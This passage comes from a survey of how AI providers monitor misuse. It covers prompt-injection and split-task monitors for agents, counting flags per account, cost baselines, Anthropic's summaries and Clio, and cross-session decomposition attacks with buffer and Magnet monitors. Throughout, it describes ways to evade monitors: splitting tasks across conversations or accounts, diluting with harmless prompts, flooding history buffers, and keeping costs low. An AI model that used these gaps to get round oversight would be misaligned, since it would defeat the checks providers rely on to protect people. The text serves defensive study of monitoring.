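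The intent monitor does little better than guessing on injected instructions. All these transcripts contain the attacker's instruction, and the monitor reacts to it even when the agent ignores it, because it rates the content of the conversation. It gave the maximum score of 10 to 63% of the harmless transcripts. No threshold could bring its false positive rate below that, so the table gives no recall. The action monitor checks what the agent did next, which is wrong only if the agent obeyed the instruction.

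A more controlled comparison supports this explanation. The researchers took one of Chen and colleagues' prompts, let the monitor read the agent's messages as well, and asked about the agent's latest action instead of the user's intention. The AUC on injected instructions rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma 4 as the monitor, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Guard models also scored lower on injected instructions than on split tasks. Their lists of forbidden content have no category for an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave. Llama Guard 4 fell from 0.913 to 0.803, and Qwen3Guard from 0.897 to 0.634.

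Reading content can still be useful against injection, despite the figure of 0.52. A content monitor can detect a planted instruction, but it can't tell whether the attack succeeded. The benchmark counts a flag as a mistake when the agent didn't obey the instruction, even though the attack was real.

Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes a lot of computation. Over 72 messages, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 72 = 2,628 messages, compared with 72 if it reads each one once. Using a smaller model can offset some of this. With only two billion parameters, the intent and action monitors both kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks, but the action monitor's AUC on injected instructions fell to 0.81, compared with 0.98 for a model of 27 billion parameters. Asking for longer reasoning in Chen and colleagues' prompts multiplied the monitor's output by between 38 and 113, but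 raised Gemma's AUC on split tasks by only 0.036 at most and slightly lowered Qwen's.

### Why flags on split tasks come early

With Gemma as the monitor, no configuration's first flag fell inside the harm window in more than half of the split tasks. Nearly all the mistimed flags came before the window opened, and late flags occurred in at most 3% of harmful transcripts.

The researchers examined 21 early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking up a target, which their rules deliberately place before the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one had no harmful content behind it. The intent monitor also runs after the user's messages, so it often flagged the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message too early for credit. When the researchers moved such flags to the agent's next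 message, the monitor's timing score rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

The timing score is therefore a harsh measure of detection, since many providers would be glad to stop a phishing campaign at the draft. But a company that trains its staff to spot phishing also needs drafts, and a monitor that stops conversations at message 14 will stop that company's too. The start of the window is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 placed the labels, and a model from OpenAI that labelled 40 of the same transcripts chose exactly the same message in 27.

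The published scores are generous in another respect, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test transcripts. With a threshold set on separate harmless transcripts, the action monitor's timing score fell from 43.3% to 21.4%, and the extract-and-evaluate monitor's fell from 49.5% to 37.8%.

### Refusals and false alarms

Some monitors flag conversations in which the agent has already declined to help. When the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun, the intent monitor still flagged 95% of the transcripts and gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because a request looks like fraud, its refusal is, in effect, further evidence of the user's harmful intent. The action monitor scored the refusals as harmless, but it had already flagged 47% of these transcripts at an earlier step. These flags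 prevent no harm and take up reviewers' time, but there is a basis for them, since the user did ask for the harmful steps.

A 10% false positive rate is also very lenient, because it means interrupting one harmless task in ten. The researchers chose it because most of their monitors could meet it. With a limit of 2%, five of the six pairings of the three basic monitors with the two threats had no usable threshold on Gemma.

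It is uncertain how well the results carry over to real users, because one model wrote almost everything in the transcripts. Mishra and colleagues found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored an AUC of almost 1 on their synthetic conversations but only 0.695 when people had written the attacks, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. They also warn about conversation length. In CoSafe, a collection of attacks they used for comparison, every gradual attack has three user turns and every direct attack has one, so a monitor can tell them apart by counting turns alone. Length is a much weaker clue in the main set of Oxford split tasks, where harmful transcripts average 30.4 messages and harmless ones 27.6. But the version with harmless requests mixed in averages 42.1 messages, and the researchers compared it with the same harmless set.

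### Checks on an agent's next action

Some products already check an agent's actions before they take effect. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model in Google's browser, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. After a veto the agent has to plan again, and repeated failures can return control to the user. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't plant instructions directly in the critic's input. The Oxford action monitor lacks this protection because it reads the attacker's text. Chrome also checks content, using a classifier that looks for planted instructions on every page the agent reads. Parker gives no detection rate for either check.

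OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* offers developers a similar check. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money as well as look up the forecast, the check blocks the transfer. With its default model, it reached an AUC of 0.993 on 1,000 synthetic samples and took a median of about 1.5 seconds. That delay adds up over a long task. The published examples of misaligned actions are also easy to spot.

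A more careful attacker would leave the agent's choice of tool alone and change only the address on an email the user had asked for. *ActGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for this attack. When the agent picks an expected tool, the monitor traces details such as addresses and commands back to the text they came from. If it finds a planted instruction there, it hides that passage and has the agent redo the step, so the user's task can continue. *AgentTracer* (2026) works out which operations and targets the user's request authorises, then checks each of the agent's actions against them.

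### What one conversation leaves out

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) points out that a monitor confined to one conversation has to infer the user's purpose from it. The paper's proposed monitor sends the assistant advice on how to handle each request, because blocking too readily would turn away honest users. This advice can make an answer more cautious, but the monitor still can't establish whether a draft phishing email is for a staff training course.

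The monitor also cannot see earlier conversations, so it may miss a task split across several of them, or the hotel reviewer's business, if the user keeps starting new ones. Distress can also deepen over weeks of separate conversations, but OpenAI's published results on long conversations about distress cover only what happens within a single conversation.

A coordinating agent can also split a task by handing each piece to a different sub-agent. A monitor that watches one sub-agent's conversation is then no better at spotting the full task than one that reads a single message. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the coordinating agent, since its conversation contains every piece, but this works only if the provider can see that conversation. Their benchmark scores each transcript separately, so it doesn't test tasks spread over several conversations, or an attacker who plants the same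 instruction in many people's inboxes.

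## Counting and summarising one account's use

The easiest way to track an account across conversations is to count its flags. A provider that screens every exchange already has the classifier's scores, so counting flags adds little work and doesn't require storing text. Usage records, such as the cost of each session, don't require it either. But a monitor has to keep some of the content to describe what a customer has been doing. Anthropic does this by having a language model write summaries and then summarise those.

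### Counting flags

In monitoring Azure, its cloud service, Microsoft bases a customer's abuse score on the number and severity of flags, the direction of the trend, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score because they suggest intent, even if the model refuses every one.

An AI model first reviews a suspicious customer's text, and Microsoft's staff may also review it if the model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

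The customer is often a business with many users of its own. Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, explains that Azure's abuse monitoring works on the customer's whole resource, meaning the installation through which the business uses the models. If one user in 5,000 is persistently abusive, that person's flags may be a tiny part of the record. Microsoft therefore has a separate tool that customers can use to score their own users, provided they send an anonymous user ID with each request. The score is a weighted sum,

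A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each *x* is one detector's result for the user in one category of harm, such as hate or violence, and each *w* is the weight given to that result. Qiyang does not give the weights.

The tool then lists either all users above a threshold or a fixed number of users with the highest scores. A list of the top twenty contains twenty people even in a week when nobody has done anything wrong, and in a week with fifty abusers it leaves out at least thirty. With a threshold, the list grows and shrinks with the amount of suspicious activity, but in a busy week it may contain more names than anyone can check.

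The customer also sees the number and share of each user's requests that were harmful. Both figures matter because 30 harmful requests out of 40 are much more worrying than 30 out of 30,000. Microsoft advises customers to check other evidence before slowing down or suspending a user.

Amazon has used a similar method on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a system that looked for recurring behaviour in the classifiers' results and did not store prompts or answers. However, AWS now keeps some or all of the traffic to certain models for up to 30 days.

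Businesses can also write their own counting rules. Elastic, a security software company, provides a ready-made alert called *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*. Every ten minutes, it counts each user's violations over the past hour and sends an alert if there are two or more. It counts each model separately, so it misses a user with one violation on each of two models. It also misses someone who waits more than an hour between attempts.

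A longer window would catch a user who spreads requests out over time, but no window length helps if the classifier gives every request a low score, as it does for the hotel reviewer, whose forty requests still have a negligible total score.

### What a session normally costs

Usage records can reveal a change in behaviour even when no classifier has flagged anything. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a gateway through which businesses can send all their requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The business does the monitoring, rather than the model's provider. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics* (Lu, Johnson and Kumar) describes how the gateway establishes what each employee or software agent normally spends.

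They reject a single spending limit because people and agents differ too much. A heavy user's bill might rise by $500 for ordinary reasons, whereas a $50 session is a tenfold jump for an agent that always spends $5. The system therefore compares each session with the user's own 95th percentile over the last 30 days, which is the cost that 95% of that user's sessions stay below. It also uses a company-wide ceiling, set at the cost that only 1% of all the company's sessions reach. A session costing *c* raises an alert if

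c > 2 × P₉₅(user) and c > P₉₉(company).

Most sessions in Cloudflare's own traffic cost well under $10, and the ceiling was $200. The table applies that ceiling to three users, the first taken from Cloudflare's example and the other two invented.

| User | 95th percentile of past sessions | New session | Multiple | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always spends $5 | $5 | $50 | 10 | No, below the $200 ceiling |
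| Engineer | $90 | $240 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Data analyst | $300 | $500 | 1.7 | No, less than twice the usual cost |

Lu and colleagues use the agent in the first row to show what a fixed limit could miss, but their own system would also miss it at their company's ceiling. The ceiling keeps the number of alerts manageable, since only about 1% of sessions can exceed it, and prevents alerts about increases of a few cents. A company with cheaper sessions would have a lower ceiling and might catch the agent.

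Such a system can detect a stolen login, an agent that has gone out of control, or an employee whose use jumps and stays high for days, all without reading any conversations. These accounts may be used only for permitted things, so rules against particular tools or actions would not stop them. Lu and colleagues write that a sudden departure from an account's usual pattern is often the first visible sign of trouble.

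Misuse that costs little goes unnoticed, and generating forty hotel reviews or a death threat would cost only pennies. The baseline also moves with the user's recent sessions, so someone who increases their spending gradually can raise their own threshold.

Even a correct alert doesn't explain why usage spiked. The cause may be a developer who pastes an entire codebase into every prompt when a few lines would do. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an employee running a side business on company time looks the same from outside as one who is secretly moving company data out through a model. Their system gives an administrator a short list of accounts to ask about, but does not judge intent or block anyone.

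Cloudflare plans to improve its monitor by sorting prompts into categories such as coding and writing. A jump in coding may be normal for an engineer, but the same jump in a category the engineer has never used would be odd. The monitor began with costs, but it will have to analyse the text of prompts to explain its alerts.

### Summaries of a click farm

In October 2024 Anthropic launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer, and a click farm could have used it to fake clicks on advertisements. Sumers and colleagues built their hierarchical summaries partly to catch this kind of misuse.

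A language model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the languages used. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the different kinds of use and any harm they might cause. At 300 tokens each, 400 summaries come to 120,000 tokens, which can be less than one original interaction.

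The report also has to help a human reviewer decide what to read. The model assigns the user's activity to one of several tiers of harm, which its instructions define with examples, and reviewers start from that tier. The report cites representative interactions, so a reviewer who doubts its account of the user can read the originals.

Suppose a user has asked Claude to click on something 400 times. If the user is testing a website, the summaries will probably describe the same few pages repeatedly and mention whether each button worked. A click farm's summaries would describe one advertisement after another on unrelated sites, without mentioning what happened after each click. The second stage can describe this difference.

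However, the first stage has to keep the right details before anyone knows which ones will matter. "The user asked for a short, positive hotel review" would accurately summarise any of the hotel reviewer's requests, but if the summaries left out the hotel's name and the fact that the guest changed between reviews, the final report might describe the user as a travel writer. A user could also plant text to mislead the summariser, so Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make this harder.

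Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed set of harms, the summariser has instructions to flag plainly harmful use even if its list doesn't cover it. It flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the list didn't explicitly mention. The people trying to buy them were probably testers. Sumers and colleagues report that, apart from known red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), the worst misuse they saw was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

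Anthropic used summaries alongside its classifiers. At the launch, it used classifiers to detect harms it expected, such as the creation of social media accounts, and used summaries partly to find out where it needed new classifiers. By August 2025 it was also using summaries to look for harmful cyber activity, and said they could help spot automated influence operations.

### Checking the summaries

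Anthropic's safeguards staff compared summaries of single interactions, from both real use and internal red-teaming, with the original text. Raters checked each summary for invented content (accuracy) and for important omissions (completeness). They could answer "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no", and "yes" or "mostly" counted as good enough to judge harm. By that standard, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough and 98% were complete enough.

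These are good results for the first stage, although the company was testing its own system. If 4% of summaries are not accurate enough, a report built from 400 of them would contain about 16 faulty ones. These would hardly hide a click farm, because the other 384 would still show the pattern. An error could matter much more if the user had made a single dangerous request and the summary of that request was faulty.

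The evidence for the account-level reports is weaker. Sumers and colleagues say these reports are harder to assess because they contain broader inferences about what a user is doing. Their reviewers read the report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample was useful because the model might have cited only the interactions that supported its conclusion.

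On this basis Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable, but they give no figure. Their procedure was also better at finding false alarms than missed cases, because reviewers had no reason to open the original conversations if a report made a harmful account look innocent. The team calculated precision and recall for the harm tiers, using its reviewers' decisions as the standard, and adjusted the instructions to improve them, but it did not publish the results.

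### Malicious tasks in a sandbox

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently of Anthropic in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 malicious tasks for an agent that controls a computer, such as adding a hidden user with full privileges or deleting the system's logs. The agents worked in a sandbox isolated from real systems, and a program checked whether they had done the damage. Another 52 tasks were ordinary harmful prompts, including requests for fake news and drug recipes.

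The basic monitor was a language model that judged the agent's actions at each step and labelled the task malicious if it flagged any of them. Across nine agents and four monitoring models, it usually caught 65% to 85% of the malicious computer tasks. It did better on the ordinary harmful prompts, where Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor caught 90% to 98%, depending on the agent. A single answer about making a drug is easier to interpret than a series of commands, each of which might be routine maintenance.

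One task instructed the agent to copy someone's pictures into an upload folder, ready for theft. When the monitor received only the commands, which created a folder and copied files into it, it classified the task as harmless. It flagged the task when it also received the instruction and the agent's reasoning, which described the copying as stealthy. With this extra material, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 76.9% of the tasks performed by an agent built on the same model, compared with 62.1% without it. The second figure excludes tasks that the agent refused before acting, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same tasks.

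More context did not always help. When an agent was told to overheat a processor until the machine shut down, a monitor that saw only the commands flagged the behaviour, but one that had also read the agent's reasoning mistook it for a legitimate stress test. A summary could cause the same mistake if it repeated an innocent explanation along with the actions.

Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summaries, using Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet to monitor the Claude Sonnet 4 agent. The summaries raised the detection rate by up to 13% over the monitor that read the agent's reasoning, which is at most about seven more detections in 52 tasks. The detection rate rose more with the newer monitor.

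This supports the idea that summaries help a model understand a long series of actions, but it doesn't show how well they work on accounts. Most of the agents' runs ended within eight to ten steps, and the monitors judged each task separately, so none of them had to find a pattern across a customer's separate conversations. The detection rate also counts only malicious tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, so the extra detections may have come with extra false alarms.

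### Grouping conversations from many accounts

Hierarchical summaries usually cover one user, so someone who spreads the work across forty accounts can still escape them. Anthropic has another system, Clio, that looks for similar conversations among many users. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. A program adds simple facts, such as the number of turns.
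2. Another model converts one of the descriptions, for instance the topic, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups.
4. A language model reads examples from each group and gives the group a title and a summary.
5. The system arranges thousands of groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

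For a chosen number of groups, k-means tries to place the centre of each group so that the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

is as small as possible. Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of conversation *i*, and *μ(i)* is the centre nearest to it. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each conversation to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average position of its members. Nobody has to specify in advance what a suspicious group would look like.

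Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. In a test with 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the original topic categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts topics, which is easier than recognising that people are working together.

For ordinary research on how people use Claude, Clio discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts and removes private details. Safety investigations omit some of these protections because investigators need to trace suspicious conversations back to the accounts behind them. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

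### What Clio found

A large group of accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that judged them one at a time had nothing to flag. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the accounts appeared on Clio's map apart from the more popular uses. Anthropic investigated, found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce spam, and removed them for coordinated abuse.

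Another group contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using the same elaborate prompt structure. This content broke the rules, and a classifier could have flagged each conversation, but Anthropic generally doesn't close an account for a single violation of this kind. The shared structure revealed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic closed them for this coordination.

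Clio also drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission. Tamkin and colleagues add that a search for matching text would have missed several of the schemes because of the formats they used. Clio grouped the conversations because they were similar in meaning.

In each case, staff investigated before closing any accounts. Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's groups, since a group can include people who have done nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, so these successes don't show how often Clio leads staff to investigate harmless users.

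A group also has to be large or distinctive enough for an analyst to notice. If forty accounts each ask for one review of the same hotel, Clio may group those requests with thousands of others for honest hotel reviews. Clio is also little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, because one conversation doesn't form a pattern.

Anthropic has also used Clio to find errors in its classifiers. A Claude model scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for concern, and the researchers compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers may have made mistakes, assuming Claude's scores were right.

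Some of the false alarms involved job applications, perhaps because a CV contains personal details that a stalker might collect. Others came from programming questions about security, and from *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing their characters' weapons and spells. The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

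Errors like these can distort a count of flags because people tend to return to the same subjects. Someone who plays *Dungeons & Dragons* with Claude every evening could build up a long record of violent content. A user who has Claude translate pornography just as often might have almost no record.

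## Adding up evidence from separate conversations

Counting flags doesn't help when a user splits a task across conversations so that none of them raises a flag. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a harmless project. Someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. The third conversation doesn't mention batteries or even a robot. The model starts each conversation afresh, but the person can combine all three answers, and so can someone with a forbidden goal.

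### Why a monitor without memory fails

A monitor that judges each conversation separately can't distinguish two people who differ only in what they asked in other conversations, just as wording alone can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question. In the Oxford benchmark, the agent's own actions often revealed that a task had been split. An attacker who only collects answers from the model and does the rest without it never produces those actions.

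The model's own refusals are a weak defence. Liao and colleagues used a language model to divide each of 600 harmful goals into five neutrally worded questions, then put the questions to eight models. On average, the models refused 3% of the questions outright and partly refused another 7%, though even a partial refusal can contain something useful.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much difference it makes to split a task across separate conversations. They gave models the parts of two tasks, making a phishing kit and making an incendiary weapon, in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new conversation. They ran every combination 20 times on each of nine models, for 1,080 runs in total. A run succeeded if the results met at least half the points on a checklist for the finished product.

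The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% in separate conversations. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate conversations, which suggests that models often refuse because they can tell what the parts add up to. Results varied widely between models. Splitting made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned no points on the weapon task, however it received the parts.

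Giving the monitor a memory of earlier conversations helps it catch a harmful task split across them only if the provider can tell which requests came from the same person. Otherwise, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, the provider can't stop split tasks without also blocking ordinary users who ask the same questions.

### Questions that a weak model can't answer alone

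Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built an early benchmark for monitors that follow a user across conversations. They assume the attacker privately runs a weak model without safeguards and also has access to a provider's strong model, which refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers.

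The researchers call the attacker's gain uplift:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here *T* is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already do the tasks, the strong model adds little, so its provider has little to prevent.

Many older safety tests fail on this point because weak models can pass them. Brown and colleagues therefore generated thousands of questions and kept only those that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models with less strict refusals could answer. About 1% met all three criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. A smaller set covers computer security.

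When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got only 1.3% right. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. Splitting had no such advantage on models that refuse less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it reached 82%, while the best jailbreak reached 88.7%. Splitting is therefore most useful against the models that refuse most, so their providers may overestimate how much protection refusals give.

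These figures need some caution. Guessing would get roughly a quarter of the questions right, and choosing the correct answer about a dangerous procedure is much easier than carrying out the procedure.

### Scoring the parts one at a time

Brown and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise parts of a harmful task. They split questions into smaller prompts, taking the harmful prompts from questions that safety-trained models refuse and the harmless ones from questions on related subjects that those models readily answer. This made the test harder than classifying ordinary traffic, where most questions are about unrelated subjects such as recipes or spreadsheets.

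The classifier was Meta's Llama Guard 3. The researchers tested it as released, then trained it on a fifth of the prompts they had collected. The table gives its AUC.

| Llama Guard 3 | Jailbreaks | Parts of split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| After training on these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

As released, the classifier was only slightly better than guessing on split tasks. Training helped with both attacks, but it used examples of the same attacks as the test, which a provider facing a new attack would not have. Even after training, the classifier scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one about a quarter of the time.

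### A list of the thirty most suspicious prompts

The simplest way to add memory is to show a model the user's most recent prompts from all conversations. This worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful. But an attacker can mix in harmless requests until the harmful ones are too far apart for this to work. If one prompt in 20 is harmful, the latest 30 will usually include only one or two harmful prompts.

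Brown and colleagues instead keep a buffer, a short list of the user's most suspicious prompts regardless of age:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores each new prompt.
2. The monitor adds the prompt to the user's list, keeps the 30 prompts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
3. A language model reads the list, from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If the answer is yes, the monitor flags the user and the provider refuses later requests.

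If *xₜ* is the latest prompt and *Bₜ* is the list after it arrives, the rule for updating the list is

Bₜ = the 30 highest-scoring prompts in Bₜ₋₁ ∪ {xₜ}.

The test used simulated users with between 10 and 400 prompts. Llama 3 70B's AUC rose from 0.71 when it judged prompts separately to 0.86 when it judged the list. The smaller Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, even though it had the benefit of training. The larger model was evidently better at connecting prompts with each other.

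The list can reveal a pattern even when every score is low. If the hotel reviewer uses the account for nothing else, 30 of the 40 reviews will stay on the list together, and a model that reads them could detect that the guest keeps changing. But if the same person also writes thrillers, the villains' threats will score higher and replace the reviews on the list.

Large numbers of harmless prompts cause the same problem. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, of which 20 are harmful. At an AUC of 0.76, a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one 24% of the time, so on average about 91 of the 380 harmless prompts will outscore a given harmful one. The list has only 30 places, so most of the harmful prompts may never get onto it. The buffer is supposed to make up for weak single-prompt scores, but it still depends on them to select prompts.

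Brown and colleagues also report precision, the share of flags that are correct, at the threshold that catches 90% of harmful cases. When one prompt in ten was harmful, precision was 15.6% for single prompts and 18.7% for the buffer. When only one in 400 was harmful, the figures were 0.4% and 18.4%. Part of the second gap arises because the buffer flags users while the classifier flags prompts, and nearly all prompts were harmless. The buffer's precision was between 13% and 19% at every level of dilution, so more than four out of five of its flags were wrong. A real provider has a much smaller share of harmful users than the simulation did, so its precision would be lower.

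This test used models from 2024. A current model would probably be better at both scoring the prompts and judging the list, so the absolute figures are less informative than the improvement from reading prompts together.

A monitor can also search stored queries for those that seem to serve the same goal as a new query. When Liao and colleagues gave one guard model five such queries instead of one, its recall rose from 52% to 74%, with almost no change in precision.

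### Magnet's record of what a user has obtained

A buffer keeps whatever looks most suspicious when it arrives. Isak and Dressman object that part of a split task may not look suspicious until the user has the other parts, and by then the monitor may have thrown it away. Their monitor, Magnet, keeps a record of what the model has given each user.

Experts first write a list of attacks and break each one into the parts it requires, which Isak and Dressman call capabilities. After each conversation, a language model reads the assistant's side and marks which capabilities it contains. For conversation *j*, this gives a vector *vⱼ*, a row of ones and zeros with one place for each capability. Magnet joins the vectors with a logical OR:

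V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

A place in *V* is 1 if it is 1 in at least one conversation. If *R* is the set of capabilities that an attack requires, Magnet flags the user when

(number of capabilities in R marked 1 in V) / (number of capabilities in R) ≥ θ

for any attack on the list. The operator chooses the threshold θ.

Suppose an attack requires three capabilities, A, B and C, and a user has three conversations.

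| Conversation | Capabilities in this conversation (A, B, C) | User's record afterwards | Share of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 2/3 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3/3 |

The second conversation repeats A, which changes nothing, and adds C. With a threshold of two-thirds, Magnet flags the user at this point, before B appears. If the operator requires all three, Magnet flags the user only after the third conversation, when the user already has everything.

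A lower threshold gives earlier warning but flags more innocent people. A freelance programmer might need A for one client in March and C for another in October, and the record, as described, has no expiry date. Anyone who works long enough in a field close to one of the listed attacks may slowly fill in its row.

Magnet is designed to ignore the user's prompts, because claiming to be a student or a security tester doesn't change what the model produced. This guards against the kind of mistake Tian and colleagues found, in which a monitor accepted an innocent explanation for overheating a processor. However, an honest user's explanation can't help them until a person reviews the flag. The reviewer does get a clear reason for the flag, such as "two of the three parts of this attack".

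### Three monitors on the same 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios, each a set of conversations from one user. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and had the same list of attacks.

The first monitor judged each conversation separately. The second used a compressed history, a design that Isak and Dressman took from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026). It compares every message with descriptions of the capabilities on the list, keeps the 20 closest matches from all the user's conversations and judges them together. It resembles the buffer, except that it ranks messages by their similarity to known attacks.

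| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision follows from the other two figures, because F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the first monitor, F1 is 2 × 0.962 × 0.446 / (0.962 + 0.446), or 0.61, whereas the ordinary average of the two figures is 0.70. F1 is closer to the lower figure, so a monitor can't score well just by being right about the few things it flags.

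The researchers describe the test set as balanced. If that means 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, the percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases. The first monitor caught 75 attacks, the compressed history 121 and Magnet 126, with three, seven and six false alarms respectively. Looking across conversations caught around 50 more attacks, with three or four more false alarms. The choice between the two kinds of memory mattered far less, and five extra attacks are too few to establish that Magnet is better, especially since its designers also built the compressed-history version it was compared with.

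The false alarm rate is hard to extrapolate to real traffic. Six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios is 3.6%, which would mean about 36,000 flags for every million harmless accounts. The harmless scenarios came from WildChat's chatbot conversations and from failed attacks. Ordinary chats are easier to recognise as harmless than the work of a programmer or chemist who regularly needs things on the list. The failed attacks were counted as harmless, but a provider might well want to know about someone who tried and failed to make a phishing kit.

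### Flooding the history with copies

An attacker who knows that a monitor keeps only 20 messages might try to fill all 20 places. To simulate this, Isak and Dressman repeated the messages from one conversation up to 25 times and measured recall on 100 attacks.

| Copies of one conversation | Compressed history: recall | Magnet: recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
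| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compressed history does worst at 20 and 25 copies, when repeated messages can fill it and push out the rest of the attack. Below 20 copies there is no clear trend, and at 15 it does better than Magnet. With only 100 attacks, chance alone can change a figure by about ten percentage points.

Magnet's recall should not fall, because a copy can't turn a 1 in the record back into a 0. The small changes probably come from the language model marking the same conversation differently on different runs. That would be a weakness in how Magnet fills in the record, which a logical OR doesn't correct. The OR also keeps any wrongly marked capability in the user's record.

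Isak and Dressman expected unrelated harmless conversations to weaken the compressed history too, but adding them made little difference to any of the three monitors in their test. Brown and colleagues found that harmless prompts damaged their buffer much more, perhaps because the prompts were on subjects close to the harmful ones. Innocent biology questions are harder for a monitor to separate from harmful biology questions than recipes are.

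### Attacks missing from Magnet's list

The comparison covers only phishing and incendiary weapons, and the monitors had a list of the parts of each. Magnet's 75% recall therefore applies only to attacks that experts had already described. Magnet has no row for recording evidence of an unlisted attack, or of an unfamiliar way of carrying out a listed one. Isak and Dressman compare this with signature-based detection in computer security, which recognises known threats well and new ones poorly. They suggest having software propose new lists but have not tested this.

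The hotel reviewer shows a different gap. An expert could add fake reviews to the list, but Magnet would record the same 1 for the fortieth review as for the first. Ignoring repetition protects Magnet from flooding, but it also prevents it from detecting harm that comes from doing an ordinary thing too often, so a provider would still need to count repetitions.

The researchers also assume that each attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the monitor. If the three conversations in the example had come from three accounts, no single account would have had all three capabilities.

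### Attacks that one conversation gives away

Spreading an attack over many conversations doesn't hide it if one of them is openly harmful. Azarafrooz tested this with 26 attacks on companies' AI agents, such as assistants for customer support or software deployment. The attacks averaged about 24 conversations each. The test also included 28 harmless scenarios, half of them designed to resemble attacks.

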